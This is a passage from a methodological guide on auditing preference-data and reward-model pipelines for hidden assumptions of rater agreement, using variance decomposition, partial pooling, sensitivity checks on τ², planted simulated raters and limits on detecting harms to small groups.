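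Agreement statistics calculated after this kind of filtering reflect the filter as well as the raters. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.389 in HelpSteer2, the previous dataset in the series, while Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for a filtered version. The two sets of pairs are not identical, but a gap this large must come mostly from the filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that quality control included removing judgments from raters who consistently disagreed with others, and that the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all judgments.

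Methods designed to preserve differences need the same scrutiny. If nobody from a group has labelled an item, NUTMEG can fill in the group's label from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same labels. Ivey and colleagues switched this off when they tested NUTMEG on real data, but they also removed any group that supplied 5% of the labels or fewer, so the smallest groups got no estimate.

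| Part of the pipeline | Setting that presumes agreement | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Combining labels | Majority vote, or keeping only similar judgments | Every original judgment |
| Removing raters | A minimum rate of agreement with others | The removed raters' judgments |
| Storing records | No rater identifier | A coded identifier for each rater |
| Fitting the reward model | One score per answer, or a heavy penalty on personal departures | The penalty or prior, converted to τ² |

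The conversion in the last row is simple for the most common penalty, which adds λ × departure² to the total loss (the negative log-likelihood). This is equivalent to assuming that people's departures from the average follow a normal curve with variance τ² = 1/(2λ). A λ of 0.5 gives the standard deviation of 1 that put Ana's chance of preferring the next long answer at 59%, and a λ of 2 gives the standard deviation of 0.5 that put it at 40%. If the code averages the loss over N judgments instead of summing it, the auditor has to multiply λ by N before converting.

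### 2. Check whether the data could reveal differences

An auditor generally can't tell from anonymous votes how much people differ, so each rater needs an identifier that stays the same across sessions. Several raters also have to judge each item, and some raters have to judge some items twice. The sets of items that raters judge should overlap, because otherwise a rater's high scores could come from either leniency or good answers.

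PluriHarms has nearly the ideal design. According to Raj, it contains 15,000 ratings from 100 raters on 150 prompts, which is enough for every rater to score every prompt. Measuring how inconsistent raters are would take far fewer ratings. About 200 repeats, spread over many raters and items, would be enough to estimate the variance of that inconsistency with a standard error of about 10%, if it follows a normal curve.

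Data with several raters per item may still be useless for the audit if somebody has already filtered them. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are easier to reproduce than weak ones. They hid one rater's judgment at a time and, when the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, checked whether the hidden rater did too. The hidden rater agreed 96% of the time when the others' average preference strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. Khorasani et al. warn that the 100% does not mean raters always agree.

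The filter probably guarantees the 100%. If "more than 2" refers to the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores, the filter would remove a pair scored 2, 2 and −1, because the gap is 3. The only split that can survive is two slight preferences on one side and one on the other.

The published counts are consistent with this. The 7,165 hidden judgments come from 2,467 pairs, which implies that all three raters took the same side on 2,349 pairs and split two to one on 118. All 118 dissents fall in the weakest category. Zhang and colleagues' definition of diverging preferences excludes splits between slight preferences, so if the filter works this way, none of the 118 pairs would count as diverging, whereas 24% of pairs in their HelpSteer2 data do. An auditor who saw only the filtered judgments would conclude that people almost never disagree.

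### 3. Divide the variance

Generalizability theory, a method from psychometrics, splits the variance of a set of ratings according to its sources. A version suited to feedback data treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + inconsistency

The item part is how good people in general find the answer, and the rater part is how lenient the rater is. The rater-by-item part is a person's stable reaction to one answer, beyond what their leniency and the answer's general quality would predict. Inconsistency is the change in rating when the same person rates the same answer again.

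The auditor can estimate the four variances by comparing pairs of ratings. Half the average squared difference between two ratings equals the total variance of the parts that they don't share. Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100, and the auditor finds these figures:

| Ratings compared | Parts that differ | Half the average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same item, two sessions | Inconsistency | 150 |
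| Two raters, same item | Rater, rater-by-item, inconsistency | 400 |
| Same rater, two items | Item, rater-by-item, inconsistency | 450 |
| Two raters, two items | All four | 600 |

The remaining variances are 600 − 400 = 200 for items, 600 − 450 = 150 for raters, and 400 − 150 − 150 = 100 for rater-by-item differences.

When two people disagree about an answer, three-eighths of the variance comes from leniency, three-eighths from inconsistency, and a quarter from stable reactions to that answer. Only the stable reactions can make people consistently prefer different answers. That quarter is an upper limit on differences in values, because some people may have read the task differently. Leniency needs further checking when the scale measures something like harm, since a person who gives everything high scores may have a stricter standard.

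Without the repeated ratings, the auditor would know only that rater-by-item differences and inconsistency add up to 250. Stable differences could then account for anywhere from none to five-eighths of the disagreement.

These variances also determine the weight for partial pooling. A person's leniency cancels out of the gap between their scores for two answers. The two rater-by-item parts give the gap a between-person variance τ² of 200, and the two inconsistency parts give it a sampling variance V of 300 if the person has rated each answer once. The person's own gap should therefore get a weight of 200/(200 + 300) = 0.40. A pipeline that gives it no weight presumes more agreement than its data support.

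Builders sometimes quote a generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between items. If the same five raters score every item, it is 200/(200 + 250/5) = 0.80. With 50 raters it is 0.98, although any two of them disagree as much as before. A high coefficient therefore means that the builder has measured the average precisely, even if people disagree about the items.

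The result can depend on how the auditor defines an error, as Chew and colleagues found when they divided the variance in VariErr NLI's labels for pairs of sentences. They first counted any departure from the consensus as an error. In their model, the log-odds of an error then had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between raters. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater later rejected it, the figures were 0.05 and 1.19. A consensus definition makes the items look difficult, because any item that splits the raters must contain errors. An auditor should therefore report the results under both definitions.

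Chew and colleagues conclude that these data fit individual truths better than a single shared one, partly because some raters accepted particular other raters' labels unusually often. This conclusion is tentative because four raters give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary, and in four of the 16 labeller-judge pairs, people judged their own labels.

Once the auditor has found stable rater-by-item differences, the next step is to check whether they are related to group membership. One test compares the agreement rate for pairs of raters from the same group with the rate for pairs from different groups. The auditor then shuffles the group labels among the raters many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. In each shuffle, all of a rater's judgments must get the same label, or the test will treat one person's repeated opinion as many independent ones. DICES, a public dataset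 of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, suits this kind of test because it has many raters per conversation and records their demographic characteristics.

### 4. Compare the three kinds of pooling on held-out judgments

An auditor can also use the variances to predict how much partial pooling will help. The squared error is τ² under complete pooling and τ² × (1 − w) under the best partial pooling, so the expected gain is τ² × w.

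Suppose the auditor in the example above wants to predict new ratings by adjusting for each rater's leniency, and each rater has given ten ratings. Leniency has a variance of 150, and the other two parts of the disagreement add up to 250, so V is 25 and w is 0.86. The squared error for a new rating falls from 400 to 271, which reduces the typical error from 20 points to 16.5.

Raj tested a more general form of this forecast, which also covers how strongly each rater responds to the reward model's score. An auditor would estimate the variances from a short pilot, then use the forecast to decide whether a full analysis is worthwhile. The table gives the predicted and observed reductions in typical error.

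| Dataset | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8.43% | 8.58% |
| PluriHarms | 8.81% | 8.64% |
| OASST2 | 8.37% | 8.33% |
| SHP | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| MultiPref | 17.96% | 0.47% |

The forecast was within 0.2 percentage points on the first four datasets, but this support is weaker than it looks. SHP has so much data per group that the weight is close to 1, so a match was expected there, as Raj acknowledges. Raj also measured the gains in a way that fits the forecast's assumptions. With a different protocol and a different selection of OASST2 data, the gain was only 1.21%.

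The forecast failed on MultiPref's comparisons. Raj attributes this to the model's assumption that ratings follow a normal distribution, and suggests other distributions for such data. Since reward models usually learn from comparisons, the forecast is least reliable for the most common kind of pipeline. An auditor can still treat a large gap between the forecast and the result as a warning that the model of the raters is wrong.

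The full comparison is more reliable. The auditor hides some of each rater's judgments, fits models with complete pooling, no pooling and partial pooling to the rest, and measures how well each model predicts the hidden judgments. Hiding a rater's latest judgments or whole conversations, as in Raj's stricter tests, reflects how people will use the system better than hiding judgments at random does.

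Average results can hide who benefits. When Raj measured how well the corrected scores predicted which answer people preferred, the Bradley–Terry loss improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a minority of raters with unusual leniency.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues propose reporting the "benefit of personalization", the smallest gain in accuracy that any group gets. They fitted two models to a standard dataset of US census records, one with and one without sex, race and immigration status. Including these characteristics cut the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3%, but raised it from 21.6% to 24.4% for the 667 non-white men with resident status in the test data. The benefit of personalization was therefore −2.8 percentage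 points.

The same data show why the auditor needs judgments that the builder did not train on. For non-white women with resident status, using the personal characteristics appeared to reduce errors by 1.1 points in the training data but increased them by 1.2 points in the test data. The test data included only 248 people from that group, so either figure could be due to chance.

Some raters will look badly served by chance, even if the pipeline serves everyone equally well. If the auditor hides five ratings per person from such a pipeline, the tenth of raters with the largest measured errors will appear to have about 2.4 times the average squared error. To avoid this, the auditor can use half of the hidden ratings to identify the worst-served raters and the other half to measure how badly the pipeline serves them.

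### 5. Vary τ² and see which decisions change

A pipeline's default matters only if it affects what people get. Suppose a builder gives a group more detailed answers if its estimated rating of such answers is above 60, and the overall mean is 50. As in earlier examples, V is 400 divided by the number of ratings. Solving the partial-pooling formula for the point where the estimate equals 60 gives:

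τ² = V × (60 − 50)/(group average − 60)

The group gets detailed answers if τ² is above this value.

| Group | Ratings | Average | V | τ² at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 64 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 100 | 58 | 4 | None |

If the evidence supports values of τ² between 15 and 75, only group A's result depends on the default. For any value in that range, group C gets detailed answers and groups B and D don't. Group A's estimate rises from 54 when τ² is 15 to 63 when it is 75. If ten more ratings from group A also averaged 80, its result would no longer depend on the default, because the estimate would exceed 60 even with τ² at 15. The auditor can therefore tell the builder which decisions are in doubt and where to collect more data.

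Setting τ² to zero gives all four groups an estimate of 50, so group C doesn't get detailed answers despite 100 ratings in favour of them. The auditor should highlight this kind of result, because every plausible value of τ² gives a different one.

Reward models have no formula this simple, so the auditor can refit the model with the penalty for a person's departures from the group halved, doubled and multiplied by ten, and record how often the answer it scores highest for each person changes. The questions where that answer changes most often deserve a closer look, especially those about contested moral issues or serious harm.

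### 6. Plant known cases

In real data, nobody knows for certain which dissenters are sincere. An auditor can therefore add simulated raters to a copy of the data, some who share a minority value and others who answer at random. The auditor then runs the unchanged pipeline on that copy and counts how often it misclassifies one kind of simulated rater as the other.

Suppose a pipeline uses 40 yes-or-no judgments from each rater to screen out careless people. The planted minority disagrees with the majority on 16 of the 40 items, and its members give an answer they don't intend 5% of the time. The auditor compares two rules. One removes anybody who agrees with the majority on less than 66% of the items. The other uses the 40 judgments to ask 20 questions twice, and removes anybody who gives the same answer both times on fewer than 15 of them.

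| Rule | Random raters removed | Minority raters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement with oneself | 98% | 1% |

Both rules remove nearly all the random raters, so a builder who tested only for carelessness would see no reason to prefer either. Testing with a planted minority shows that the agreement rule can't distinguish its members from people clicking at random.

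The auditor should also plant other kinds of careless rater. Someone who always clicks the first answer will pass the repeat test perfectly unless the pipeline changes the order of the answers the second time. For personalized models, the auditor should also count how many random raters end up with a strong estimated preference.

This kind of audit has precedents. Ivey and colleagues simulated a minority, and Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in PRISM. Raj added adversarial raters to the data and found that partial pooling still predicted ratings better than separate estimates at every level of contamination tested. That is reassuring about average error, but it doesn't show how often partial pooling would treat a sincere minority as adversaries.

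Repeating the exercise with smaller minorities and weaker preferences shows the smallest difference the pipeline can detect. Without that figure, a finding of "no differences" could mean that people agree or that the audit was too weak to detect their differences.

### What an audit can miss

Small groups are the hardest to audit. If ten raters from one group and 100 from another score the same answer, and the groups' true averages differ by 10 points, a standard test at the 5% level has only a 33% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 raters in each group, the chance is 94%. Both figures assume the variances from the third step.

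Having the ten raters score more answers helps only up to a point, because a lenient rater is lenient on every answer. Differences in leniency alone give the average of ten raters a standard error of 3.9 points, however many answers they score.

Testing many groups makes this worse. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if no groups differ. The usual correction divides the threshold by 20, but the test then detects the small group's 10-point difference only 6% of the time. An auditor does better to choose a few groups in advance, based on who an error could harm, and to treat differences in any other group as leads to follow up with new data.

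The raters may also differ from the chatbot's users. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, but required relevant degrees for science questions and software work experience for coding questions. These requirements make sense for judging whether an answer is correct, but specialists may agree more than the public about how much explanation an answer needs. The specialists' ratings alone can't show whether they do, so the auditor would have to collect judgments from a sample of users, though even those would not be a complete record of what people value.

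Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that some harms are undetectable with realistic amounts of data. Their auditor has d groups of equal size with m test cases each. The task is to tell a personalized model that improves accuracy by at least ε in every group from one that harms at least one group. For any test the auditor could use, there are situations in which its rate of missed harms plus its rate of false alarms is at least:

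1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

Guessing gives two error rates that total 100%. The paper defines its error as the average of the two rates, but an auditor who always gives the same verdict has an average of 50%, so the average can't be forced any higher. The bound makes sense only for the sum.

With 50,000 test cases and a gain of one percentage point, four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 groups of 3,125 people, and the formula gives a bound of 53%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat anything above 50% as too unreliable, so they would allow at most three characteristics. Even a sample of all eight billion people would be too small for 19 characteristics, because the bound rises from 13% with 18 characteristics to 97% with 19.

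They also offer a rule of thumb that each group should have more test cases than there are groups. This rule is far too lenient when gains are small. In the example with 16 groups, each group has nearly 200 times as many cases as the rule requires, and the test is still unreliable.

These are worst cases, and an auditor who can assume more about the data may do better. In an experiment based on the census records, the error in estimating the benefit of personalization was sometimes smaller than the worst-case minimum. But the theory also assumes that the groups are the same size, which is rarely true in practice. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) relaxes several of the earlier assumptions and still finds that the data often can't validate personalization, particularly in classification tasks, such as predicting which of two answers a person will prefer.

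An auditor who assumes that personalization affects different groups in similar ways could partially pool the measured gains and get a more precise estimate for each group. But partial pooling needs a value for τ², which measures how much the gains vary between groups, and small groups provide little evidence about it. The auditor's choice of τ² would then be a default too, and the auditor should publish it with the results, along with the smallest harm to each group that the audit could have detected.
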